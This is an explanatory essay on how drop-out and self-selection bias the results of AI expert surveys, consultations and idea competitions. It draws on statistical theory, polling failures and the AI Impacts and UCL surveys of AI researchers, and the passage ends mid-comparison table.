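# Drop-out and self-selected raters in AI surveys, consultations and idea competitions

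## Where do people drop out of an AI foresight exercise, and where do they select themselves?

An AI foresight exercise collects judgements about the future of artificial intelligence, or about what to do about it. Some are surveys that ask AI researchers when machines will reach some level of ability, or how likely a catastrophe is. A forecasting panel is a standing group whose members put probabilities on such questions, often several times over months or years. A Delphi study is a survey in rounds, in which experts see the group's earlier answers and may revise their own. Some organisers run competitions for ideas on how to make AI safe. Governments hold consultations that anyone can usually answer, and citizens' assemblies bring members of the public together to hear evidence and deliberate.

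Funders and ministries rely on AI foresight exercises because nobody can measure the AI of 2030 in advance. Many of these exercises have an idea stage, in which participants propose answers, questions or ideas, and a rating stage, in which participants score or rank those proposals. The group that rates is often smaller than the group that proposed, and it often consists of volunteers. The resulting ranked list represents the opinion of the people who were still taking part at the end, though readers tend to take it as the opinion of "experts" or of "the public".

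### From the list to the score

People are first lost before any invitations go out, when organisers draw up a sampling frame, the list of people they could invite. Anyone not on it cannot take part. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) built its list mainly from researchers whose papers the team had picked as examples of 105 areas of technical AI safety research, so people who work on AI safety without publishing were unlikely to be on it. Survey researchers call the resulting distortion coverage error.

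The conditions attached to an invitation also affect who takes part. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, asked residents of EU countries to write short stories about how generative AI might damage the news environment five years on. They recruited only fluent English speakers through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and paid everyone the same fee. In a trial launch, people from low-income member states signed up in disproportionate numbers, plausibly because the fee was worth more to them, so the team set quotas by national income.

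Most people who are invited do not take part. This is called unit non-response, and it is usually measured by the response rate, the share of those invited who took part. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. Of the 826 people whose invitations could be tracked, 163 (20%) completed the survey. If all 163 are among the 272, the other 109 came through a public form on which experts could put themselves forward, or through outreach in professional networks.

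Entry by a public form is the clearest case of self-selection, which means taking part by choice rather than by random draw. A public form also has no response rate, since nobody knows how many people saw it. *Standard Definitions* (2023), the manual of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, advises against the term "response rate" for volunteer samples even when the organiser knows how many people were invited, because a high figure among volunteers does not necessarily mean a lower risk of bias. Some practitioners say "participation rate" instead.

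Any such rate also depends on whether analysts count people who started, people who finished or people whose answers they kept. AAPOR separates complete questionnaires from partial ones and break-offs, and asks researchers to set the boundaries before collecting data. Under one of its example rules, a questionnaire is complete if the respondent answered more than 80% of the questions and partial if they answered 50% to 80%. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers and report 53 respondents, about one in ten, but that count includes everyone who assessed at least one of the 105 areas.

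Organisers can still exclude entrants at the idea stage by rejecting their proposals. Kieslich and colleagues collected 156 stories, 52 each from news consumers, content creators and technology developers. They removed 20 as off topic and 17 as probably written by a chatbot or in too much of a hurry. Both grounds were reasonable, but the removals left 35 stories from consumers and 43 from developers.

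Attrition, the loss of people who took part in an earlier stage or wave, comes next. Saeri and colleagues kept 214 of their 272 experts (79%) through all three rounds. Small studies can lose a much larger share without the totals showing it. In the Delphi study behind *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), on the future of European AI governance, 22 experts answered the first round and 19 the second. The two rounds drew on 29 different people, so only 12 answered both, while ten left after the first round and seven joined for the second. A change in an average between those rounds could therefore reflect changed opinions or a different mix of experts.

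The last loss occurs during rating, where few raters score everything. Survey researchers call it item non-response when a participant leaves a question unanswered, and many AI exercises encourage it because nobody is an expert on everything. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. The team warns that specialists may be especially alarmed about their own subject, and that people who nominate themselves for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

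When there are fewer raters, one person's answer can change the ranking. O'Brien and colleagues scored how promising each area was by multiplying its average importance by its average tractability, both rated from 1 to 5. The top area, on how new abilities emerge as models grow, scored 21.25. Four people rated its tractability but only three rated its importance, so at least one person who rated its tractability did not rate its importance. If that person had given its importance a neutral 3, the average would have fallen from 5.0 to 4.5 and the score to about 19.1, level with the area in fifth place. Of the 105 areas, 29 had too few ratings to be ranked.

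These losses multiply. For panels that recruit by random draw, AAPOR requires a cumulative response rate, the product of the rates at each step. The research organisation NORC sells access to its own panel, so it has an interest in comparing response rates. Its *Why Is Your Response Rate Lower Than Those of Other Probability Panels?* (2024) gives a made-up example in which 10% of invited households join, 60% of those fill in the first questionnaire, 30% of that group are still active some years later, and 60% of the active ones answer a given survey. The cumulative response rate is 1.08%, but a company that reports only the last step can advertise 60%.

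### Lost ideas

The effect of drop-out on the result depends on when people leave. If they leave before or during the idea stage, the exercise loses the ideas they would have contributed.

*Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) used separate surveys of Americans to collect remedies and to rate them. Forty people read stories in which generative AI did harm through the media, and each proposed twelve remedies, naming who should act and what they should do. The researchers merged duplicates and cut remedies that no policy could carry out, reducing about 480 proposals to 228. Then 86 other people rated random subsets of these. Only one person had proposed that technology companies should need users' consent before training personalisation algorithms on their data, but raters placed the idea among the highest priorities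 for its topic and gave it an average agreement of 6.24 out of 7. If that person had dropped out before proposing it, the raters would never have seen it, and the results would not have shown that it was missing.

If a fraction *p* of people would think of an idea, the chance that none of *n* participants proposes it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Each topic in that study went to about 12 of the 40 proposers, so an idea that would occur to one person in ten had a 28% chance of not being proposed. If half of the 12 had dropped out, the chance would have been 53%.

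That is the mild case, because it assumes people drop out at random. If the people who would have had the idea are the ones who stay away, *p* among the participants falls to zero, and recruiting more participants of the same sort does not help. The stories Kieslich and colleagues collected offer some evidence of this. Only news consumers wrote about mental harm and media fatigue, only content creators raised the blurring of journalism and advertising, and only technology developers raised the lack of regulation. With about 40 people in each group, some of these differences are probably due to chance, and a second sample of developers might well have mentioned media fatigue. Still, surveying only developers would have produced a shorter and different list of harms.

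The only way to recover an idea that nobody submitted is to reopen the idea stage. The standard repair for an unbalanced sample is weighting, which counts some respondents more and others less so that the group matches known features of the population, but it can only adjust answers that people gave. O'Brien and colleagues sensibly asked their respondents to name research areas missing from the list, but the survey had a single round, so the other respondents could not score the additions.

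### Moved scores

When people leave after proposing ideas but before scoring them, the list of ideas stays complete but the scores change.

Foresight exercises are often designed so that different people create and evaluate the scenarios. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 59 papers from 2015 to early 2025 in which computer scientists used scenarios, short narratives of possible futures, to think about emerging technologies. AI was the main subject of 21. Participants helped create the scenarios in 17 papers, though without equal power over the project. The creators also evaluated the scenarios in 12 of these, and non-experts evaluated them in four of the other five. Another 21 papers only consulted people, mostly by asking them to comment on or rank scenarios that experts had written. In 14 of those 21, the creators were not the evaluators,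 and in nine of the 14 the evaluators tended to be non-experts. In three more papers the researchers wrote and judged the scenarios themselves.

This implies that creators judged their own work in about 22 of these 41 papers and other people judged it in 19. The counts describe how researchers set up their studies and don't measure drop-out. If thirty people wrote scenarios in a workshop and only the twelve keenest came back to judge them, the workshop would presumably still count as one where creators and evaluators were the same.

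This example, with invented numbers, shows how a ranking can change when only some participants return to rate the ideas. An organiser invites 2,000 people, 400 of them worried about AI. Of the 2,000, 300 enter the exercise, including 120 of the worried people. Later 90 of the entrants come back to rate the ideas, and 60 of them are worried. Every worried person would give idea A 8 points, and everyone else would give it 5. Everybody would give idea B 6 points.

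| Group | Worried | Not worried | Share worried | Mean for A | Mean for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 invited | 400 | 1,600 | 20% | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| 300 entrants | 120 | 180 | 40% | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| 90 raters | 60 | 30 | 67% | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The last mean for A, for example, is (60 × 8 + 30 × 5) / 90 = 7.0. B beats A by 0.4 points among everyone invited, but A is slightly ahead among the entrants and leads by a full point among the raters. Nobody in the example changes their mind, so A overtakes B only because of who stayed.

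The 1.4-point difference between 7.0 and 5.6 is selection bias, the gap between the participants' result and the result for everyone of interest that is caused by who took part. Of this gap, 0.6 points arise when people decide whether to enter and 0.8 when they decide whether to return. Both parts come from differences in response propensity, a person's probability of taking part. A worried person has a 30% probability of entering and then a 50% probability of returning, or 15% overall. The overall probability for the others is just under 2%, so a worried person is eight times as likely to end up among the raters.

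The same departures do not bias Idea B's score, because worried and unworried people rate it alike. Drop-out biases a score only when people's likelihood of taking part is correlated with the opinion being measured. Survey statisticians have expressed this relationship in a formula.

An organiser who knew that 20% of the invited people were worried could weight the 90 raters to match that share. Weighting would make the estimate less precise. Statisticians express precision as the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would be as precise as the weighted or biased one. But the organiser would first have to know who was worried, and most invitation lists record only a name, an employer and an email address.

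## When does it matter who is missing?

The formula starts from two numbers for each person on the invitation list: *y*, the score the person would give, and *p*, the person's response propensity. Imagine the organiser repeating the exercise many times with the same list. In an average run, each person adds *p* × *y* to the total score and *p* to the number of participants. The participants' average therefore comes out close to the average of *p* × *y* over the whole list, divided by the average of *p*. Subtracting the true average of *y* leaves

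selection bias ≈ Cov(*p*, *y*) / (average of *p*)

The covariance, Cov(*p*, *y*), is the average of *p* × *y* minus the product of their averages. It is positive when people who would give higher scores are more likely to take part, and zero when propensity *p* and score *y* are uncorrelated.

In the invented example, the 400 worried people had a propensity of 0.15 and the other 1,600 had a propensity of 0.01875, so the average was 0.045. For idea A, the average of *p* × *y* is 0.2 × 0.15 × 8 + 0.8 × 0.01875 × 5 = 0.315. Subtracting 0.045 × 5.6 = 0.252 gives a covariance of 0.063. The raters' average was therefore too high by 0.063 / 0.045 = 1.4 points. For idea B, the covariance is zero.

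The average propensity is simply the expected response rate. A higher rate shrinks the bias only if the covariance does not grow along with it. Suppose the organiser sends a reminder that doubles the number of raters in one group or in both:

| Who responds to the reminder | Worried raters | Other raters | Response rate | Mean for A | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 30 | 4.5% | 7.0 | 1.4 |
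| Both groups | 120 | 60 | 9.0% | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| Only the worried | 120 | 30 | 7.5% | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| Only the others | 60 | 60 | 6.0% | 6.5 | 0.9 |

A reminder that gets everybody to respond more produces the highest response rate but does not reduce the bias, while one that gets only worried people to respond more makes the result worse.

### An exact version

The propensity formula describes an average over imaginary repetitions. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, replaced the propensity with what actually happened: *R* is 1 for a person who took part and 0 for everyone else. The participants' average is then exactly the average of *R* × *y* over the population divided by the average of *R*, which is *f*, the share of the population that took part. By the same subtraction as before, the error is exactly Cov(*R*, *y*) / *f*. A covariance equals a correlation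 times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a variable that is 1 for a share *f* of people and 0 for the rest is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing by *f* gives

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between taking part and opinion, and σ is the standard deviation, or spread, of opinion in the population. The identity is pure algebra and needs no assumption about how people came to take part. It does assume that the participants' recorded answers are true.

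In the example, *f* is 0.045, so √((1 − *f*)/*f*) is 4.61. The spread of scores for A is 1.2, so ρ is 1.4 / (4.61 × 1.2), or about 0.25.

A simple random sample of *n* people has an average squared error of about σ² / *n*. Setting this equal to the raters' squared error gives their effective sample size, *n* = σ² / error² = 1.44 / 1.96, or 0.73. The ninety raters are less accurate than one person drawn at random, because they miss the true average by 1.4 points and a single random person would typically miss it by 1.2.

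A standard confidence interval does not reflect this error. For the 90 raters it runs from about 6.7 to 7.3, well above the true 5.6. If the organiser had invited 20,000 people and 900 had responded in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 6.9 and 7.1, still around the wrong number. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

### Response rates are a poor guide

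Of the Americans the Pew Research Center tried to reach by telephone, 37% responded in 1997 and only 6% in 2018, according to Bradley's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Quantifying and mitigating selection bias in probability and nonprobability samples*. This drop would directly measure how much worse surveys have become only if bias rose in step with refusals.

In 2008 Groves and Peytcheva compiled the results of 59 specialised studies of non-response bias and found very little correlation between a survey's non-response rate and its bias, according to a 2013 report by the US National Academies. The report adds that extra effort to raise response can increase the bias of some estimates, as in the third row of the table above. Some surveys with response rates as low as 10% have produced highly accurate estimates.

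A high response rate limits how far missing respondents can bias a result. If 85% of a population answer a yes/no question, the missing 15% can shift the result by at most 15 percentage points, whatever they think. If 6% answer, the limit is 94 points, which is too high to be useful in practice. The US education statistics agency requires researchers to analyse non-response bias whenever the response rate falls below 85% (Si, Little and colleagues, 2022, *Nonresponse Bias Analysis in Longitudinal Studies*). Using the rate to decide when to check for bias seems sensible, since analysts can't tell from the rate alone how much they will find.

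### What large samples got wrong

To measure selection bias, pollsters need to know the true answer, and they seldom do. Covid vaccination in the United States was an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys of American adults with that count.

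| Survey | How people came in | Answers | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, with Carnegie Mellon University | Invitations to a random sample of Facebook users | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Bureau's Household Pulse | Texts and emails to randomly drawn households | about 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | Panel recruited by post from random addresses | about 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

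In April 2021, the Facebook survey had an effective sample size below 10. The smallest survey's 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

Education explains some of the gap. People without a college degree were under-represented in the Facebook sample by nearly 20 points, and they were also less likely to be vaccinated. But the Census Bureau weighted its answers by education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship also contributed, since it correlates with both vaccination and answering surveys.

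Response rates would not have revealed the problem. The Household Pulse survey's response rate was 6.4% in January 2021 and 7.4% in the wave that ended on 10 May, according to *Reasons for COVID-19 Non-Vaccination from 2021 to 2023*, while its error in estimating vaccination grew from a few points to 14. (There was less room for error in January, when few people were vaccinated.) *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner comparison. An Indian telephone poll with a response rate of 55% overestimated vaccination by 14 points on average, while Axios–Ipsos, with 50%, overestimated it by 1.4 points over a comparable period of the vaccine campaign. The 50% probably counts only people already on the Ipsos panel, so the two rates may not be strictly comparable.

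Both of the large American surveys began with a random draw but lost its benefit when most of the invited people did not answer. In her thesis, Bradley argues that the first stage where random selection breaks down dominates the final bias, and that a later random draw does not undo that bias. So in an exercise with an idea stage and a rating stage, an organiser who picks raters by lottery from the people who volunteered ideas still has a sample of volunteers.

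The correlations behind these misses were small (ρ was about 0.008 for the Facebook survey in the US), but a small correlation can cause a large error when the population is large. Meng shows that the error, measured in standard errors of a random sample of the same size, equals ρ × √(*N* − 1), where *N* is the size of the population. A correlation of 0.005 produces an error of about a fifth of a standard error in a field of 2,000 researchers, and of 76 standard errors among the 231 million Americans eligible to vote in 2016.

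Small fields are not necessarily safe, because ρ itself depends on what share of the population takes part. If the organiser in the example had invited 2 million people in the same proportions and got the same 90 back, the bias would still be 1.4, but ρ would drop from 0.25 to 0.008. Similarly, the Indian edition of the Facebook survey had about half the ρ of the American one, but its typical error was 39 points against 13, because it reached a far smaller share of a larger population. A correlation from a national poll therefore can't be used to judge a survey of 2,000 experts.

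### Opt-in polls

Election results also provide the true answer, but only after the vote. Using a large academic survey, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for Trump voters in 2016. At that level, the answers of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

The most recent evidence concerns the 2024 election. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined a survey of 60,000 Americans from the polling company YouGov's opt-in online panel, which had about 2 million American members in 2021, less than 1% of adults. The survey's organisers tried to make up for this by drawing adults at random from census data and matching each one to the most similar panel member. Before any weighting, the matched sample was typically off by about 5 points on Harris's share of a state's vote and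 about 13 on Trump's.

A larger sample barely raised the effective sample size, which was 19 for Texas's 4,222 respondents and 12 for Vermont's 85. After an adjustment for turnout, ρ for Trump voters was −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in Meng's 2016 data, so the skew was still present eight years later despite considerable effort to remove it. Some of Trump's shortfall may have another cause. Harris's share was nearly right, so many of the missing Trump votes must have been recorded as "neither", and some of those answers could come from people who took part but would not name him or did not vote.

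Chooi could also correct the 2024 figures using the 2016 correlation, which cut the typical error for Trump from 13 points to 5. This worked because an earlier election had revealed the size of the bias. Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it took part. Most AI foresight exercises ask questions that no later count will settle, such as which risk deserves the most attention, so their organisers can't learn ρ from the previous round either.

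### Why one survey can be right and wrong at once

The covariance involves a particular opinion, so each question in a survey has its own bias. The same 60,000 people gave a fair picture of Harris's support and a poor one of Trump's. So nobody can certify a group of participants as representative in general. Meng insists that data quality exists only relative to a particular analysis.

Many reasons for not answering have little to do with anyone's views on AI. An invitation lands in a spam folder, or a researcher has a grant deadline or a new baby. Such reasons lower the response rate but leave the covariance between responding and views on AI close to zero.

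Interest in the topic is especially likely to bias results because it can affect both who responds and what they answer. Someone who has spent years worrying about AI is more likely both to open a message headed "survey on AI risk" and to give worried answers. Yang and colleagues suspect the same of Covid questionnaires, and Saeri and colleagues raised the possibility about their own experts.

Bradley's thesis reports that in the 2020 American election, people who voted before election day were more likely to answer pollsters and were also more strongly for Biden than Democrats who had not yet voted. This contributed to large errors in many polls, she writes, including one in late October that had Biden 17 points ahead in Wisconsin, a state he won by 0.6 points. Pollsters for the *New York Times* and Siena College noticed that the link persisted after their usual weighting, and began to weight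 by whether people had already voted. They could do so because some American states publish who has voted early, but there is no comparable public record of who is worried about AI.

### Medians, extreme shares and rankings

Many foresight exercises report medians, which are less sensitive than means to a few extreme answers but protect against selection bias only some of the time. The median score for idea A is 5 among both the 2,000 people invited and the 300 entrants, although the mean is 0.6 higher among the entrants. Among the 90 raters the median is 8, because worried people now make up more than half of the group. The median shifts only slightly with the mix of participants when opinions cluster around the middle, but it can move from one camp's answer to the other's when a field is split in two.

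Self-selection can greatly distort the estimated share of people with extreme views. If 2% of a population think a catastrophe is more likely than not, and they are eight times as likely to take part as everyone else, they will make up about 14% of the participants. Meng's identity applies exactly to such a share, because a share is an average of zeros and ones.

Topic interest can inflate such shares even when the average is accurate. If 10% of a population would score a statement 1, 10% would score it 9 and the rest 5, and people at both ends are eight times as likely to answer, the mean and median stay at 5. But the share at the two ends rises from 20% to 67%, so the population looks more polarised than it is. Competitions are harder still because they single out the best entry. Meng leaves open how to define data quality when the aim is to find a population's maximum or minimum.

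Missing raters can change a ranking only if the bias they cause differs between the items being ranked. If returning raters give every idea an extra point, the order does not change. Two ideas swap places only when the difference between their biases is larger than the true gap between their scores. In the example, that difference was 1.4 and the gap was 0.4.

The vaccine surveys provoked a dispute on this point. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) replied to an early draft by Bradley and colleagues. Reinhart and Tibshirani ran the Facebook survey, so they had a stake in its reputation, but their argument is good. They designed the survey to track changes and compare places, and a bias that is roughly constant across weeks or places cancels out of such comparisons. In late March 2021, when the states had similar vaccination rates and were hard to rank, the survey's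 ordering of them agreed only weakly with the official one. Even so, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to agree as well. By early May the rank correlation was about 0.8, where 1 means the same order. By the summer, matching the survey would have taken a random sample of 15,000 to 20,000 people.

Yang and colleagues later found much the same for changes over time. The Facebook survey's effective sample size was typically 15 for the level of vaccination in a given week and about 10,000 for the change from one week to the next. But the errors did not cancel completely between weeks, so the survey tracked short-run trends much better than long-run ones. The weekly change was typically off by 0.7 points, and errors of that size in the same direction add up to about 10 points over the 14 weeks they studied, which is roughly how much the error in the level grew.

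Self-selection is more likely to distort a ranking of ideas about AI than a ranking of American states. Each state's residents answered the same question about themselves, and there was some reason to expect a similar skew in every state. In a rating stage, the same small group scores many ideas, and raters often come back because they are attached to some of those ideas. This bias raises the scores of particular ideas, so comparing the ideas does not cancel it.

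## Do AI researchers who answer surveys differ from those who do not?

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That result describes the whole field only if the researchers who ignored the survey think much like those who answered it. Organisers cannot look up the views of people who never replied, so they rely on indirect evidence. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, has published more of this evidence than most organisers.

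### The AI Impacts survey

The latest round with published results is from 2023. AI Impacts ran another in 2024, and Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 that the 2024 results were coming soon. They do not seem to have appeared since.

For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published the year before at one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. In October 2023, 2,778 people answered at least one question, or 15% of the working addresses. About 95% of them finished the questionnaire, for a completion rate of 14%.

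The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to keep people's views about risk from affecting whether they took part. But it included some of the organisers' names and links to earlier surveys, so researchers could work out more.

The team also tested payment by offering $50 to one group of about 1,000 people and nothing to another group of the same size. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The questionnaire took a median of about 16 minutes. Payment can also reduce bias, because it attracts people who have no particular interest in the topic.

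The survey's most famous result comes from a question about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed that such machines would exist one day and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%, and 57.8% of respondents gave it at least 5%, while 37.8% gave it at least 10%. Most respondents also answered one of three questions about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, with medians of 5%, 10% and 5%.

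### Refusing on principle

Critics object that researchers who find talk of extinction silly will delete the survey invitation, while those who worry about it will answer. If so, the covariance formula predicts that the survey will overstate how worried researchers are.

The objection that respondents may differ from non-respondents is older than the AI Impacts surveys. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 that 170 of 549 invited experts (31%) answered. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, refused and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To find out what other non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random and pressed them by personal email to answer, and three did. Three answers are too few to reveal a difference, and they came from people whom a personal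 email could persuade, so they are weak evidence about people like Dreyfus.

Nobody knows how many of the 15,681 researchers who did not answer in 2023 felt as Dreyfus did. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain themselves. Twelve people out of tens of thousands used it, and two gave reasons connected with their opinions. One said that such surveys help advocates of slowing AI down, and the other that they draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". AI Impacts takes this as a hint that perhaps 10% of non-respondents don't answer because of their views, but doubts that the share is that high. Grace concedes that the reasons people give are hard to interpret, since someone who says they have no time might have found some if they had been more worried.

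### Leaving midway

Some critics suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI started the survey, saw the questions about extinction and quit in disapproval. AI Impacts has a good answer: 95% of those who started the survey finished it, which leaves little room for bias from people dropping out.

Among 100 researchers ranked from least to most worried, the median lies between the 50th and 51st. If the five least worried leave, those two become the 45th and 46th of 95, close to the 47.5th percentile. If another 5% at the bottom then skip the question, the original median lies at about the 45th percentile of the remaining answers. AI Impacts checked both percentiles in its data, and the answer at each was 5%, the same as the median. The median barely moves because many people gave similar answers. A fifth of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5% but below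 10%.

The argument does not apply to the previous round. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of the same paper, report that only 536 of 738 respondents (73%) finished the 2022 survey. If the 27% who dropped out had all been the least worried, the true median would lie at about the 32nd percentile of the recorded answers.

Drop-out might also explain an apparent change in opinion. The share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, which looks like declining worry. But 559 people answered that question in 2022, three-quarters of those who took part, against 97% in 2023. If everyone missing in 2022 had been below 10%, the true share that year would have been 36%, and there would have been no fall at all. That is an extreme assumption, and opinions may well have changed. (Forecasting panels such as the Longitudinal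 Expert AI Panel make changes easier to interpret, but they lose members along the way.)

Grace of AI Impacts also argues from the 95% that if few people leave when they see the questions about extinction, few can have stayed away because they expected them. This argument is weaker, because someone who has already opened the survey and will receive $50 for finishing it has much more reason to put up with a question they dislike than someone deciding whether to open an email.

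### Looking and leaving

AI Impacts estimates that around 15% of the people who look at the survey's questions leave without answering any. They can see at most three pages before the survey requires an answer, and only the third mentions extinction, so many probably leave before they reach it.

Some researchers might decide whether to answer because they recognise the organisers. In 2022 Grace sent out invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its concern about AI risk. Every combination had a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders, though she stresses that this was not a careful experiment. The test also measured only how many people answered. A logo that attracted some worried researchers and put off as many unworried ones would bias the result without changing the response rate.

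### People who had hardly thought about it

The survey asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. 10.3% chose "a great deal", which the questionnaire described as having a particular interest in the topic. Grace reasons that almost everyone who works on AI safety would have chosen that answer, so safety researchers made up at most about a tenth of the respondents.

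Her strongest reply is that respondents who said they had thought about the subject "very little" or "a little" gave a median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment of 5%, the same as all respondents. People who have barely considered a topic are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because they feel strongly about it. Among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal", the median was 9%.

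This shows that committed worriers did not produce the 5% median on their own, but the views of non-respondents remain unknown. The respondents who had thought little about the subject still chose to take part, and they may differ from colleagues who had thought equally little and did not respond. This group also excludes researchers like Dreyfus, who had thought about the subject for decades and rejected the premise. Grace and colleagues add that the link between thought and worry is hard to interpret, because either may cause the other.

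### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

The most direct check is to compare public information about respondents and non-respondents. Grace and colleagues looked up gender, region, career stage, citations and whether the person worked in industry for random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Organisers had made similar comparisons for the 2016 survey and for one that Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019.

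| Group | Likelihood of responding, relative to everyone invited | What their answers were like |
|---|---|---|
| Works in industry | 61% | Same median extinction risk as academics (5%) |
| Women | 66% | Less extreme expectations, good or bad |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% | Citations had no significant effect on expected dates for human-level AI |
| Asia | 84% | Higher median extinction risk (10%) and earlier dates |

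People in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who had done their undergraduate study there gave higher risk estimates, so correcting for this difference would raise the survey's overall risk estimate. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, but there are too few of them for their response rate to affect the results much. If women are 10% of the people invited and respond at 66% of the average rate, they make up 6.6% of respondents, a shortfall of 3.4 percentage points. Even if women's average answer differed from men's by ten points, correcting the shortfall would change the overall average by about a third of a point.

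Industry researchers and highly cited researchers were less likely to respond. This is a limitation, since they include many of the people building the most advanced systems. Among respondents, however, working in industry or being highly cited made little difference to the answers that were checked.

The comparison can only detect bias linked to publicly available characteristics, such as age, gender and citation count. If academics who are worried about AI are more likely to respond than others with the same characteristics, the table above will not show it.

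### How much bias would it take?

The median stays at 5% or above as long as at least half of the field would give the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. Among respondents, 57.8% did, so non-respondents would change the result only if they were different enough to bring the share for the whole field below half. The table below considers each suspected distortion separately, under worst-case assumptions.

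| Assumption | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| No bias | 57.8% |
| 5% left midway, and all of them would have given less than 5% | 54.9% |
| All who had thought "a great deal" gave 5% or more, and none of them should count | 53.0% |
| 10% of non-respondents stayed away because they would have given less than 5% | 52.9% |
| Two in twelve non-respondents did so | 49.6% |
| 15% looked at the questions and left, and all of them would have given less than 5% | 49.1% |

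In each row, everyone else invited is assumed to have the same views as the respondents. Most of these worst cases are implausible. For instance, it is hard to believe that everyone who looked at the survey and left was unworried, since many of them probably never reached the page that mentions extinction. But the margin is small, and in two of the rows the median already falls slightly below 5%.

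If worried people were generally more willing to answer surveys, that could have the same effect without anyone refusing on principle. Suppose half the field gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance and half gave it less. The survey would still have produced its 57.8% if 17.4% of the more worried half and 12.7% of the less worried half had responded. The less worried half would then have responded at 84% of the average rate, the same figure the team measured for Asia. The gap in response rates between industry and everyone else is much larger.

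It would take a much larger difference in response rates to push the median to zero. At least 64% of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability above zero, so researchers who see some chance of it would have to be at least 1.8 times as likely to respond as those who see none. The survey is therefore good evidence that a large part of the field takes the risk seriously, but weaker evidence that the typical researcher puts it at 5%.

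Shares in the upper range are less reliable. If the people who gave at least 10% were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be 23% rather than 38%.

Zhang and colleagues' survey suggests some caution about the AI Impacts median. Grace and colleagues report that Zhang's survey went to 2,652 researchers who had published at two of the same conferences, and that 524 (20%) took part. It offered the same five outcomes, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. The response rates are similar, so they can't explain the difference. It may come from the mix of people who responded or from the rest of the questionnaire, since these answers are sensitive to context. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who gave a probability for each of several fixed years expected human-level machines in 34 years,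 while those who gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities expected them in 17.

Grace accepts that non-response bias is hard to eliminate. She suggests that a better test would be to pay some people much more than $50 and see how the result changes. If many more people responded to the larger payment and the median stayed at 5%, the objection that non-response biased the result would be much weaker.

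### The University College London survey

A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed a much broader group in the summer of 2024 and published first results in 2025. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, drew a random sample of 99,516 from the 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of an online repository since 2020. Their list includes scientists who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it, while the AI Impacts list is limited to authors at the field's leading venues. They offered no payment, and the survey was in English only.

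| Stage | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses emailed | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Started | 2,778 (13.8%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Counted in the results | 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

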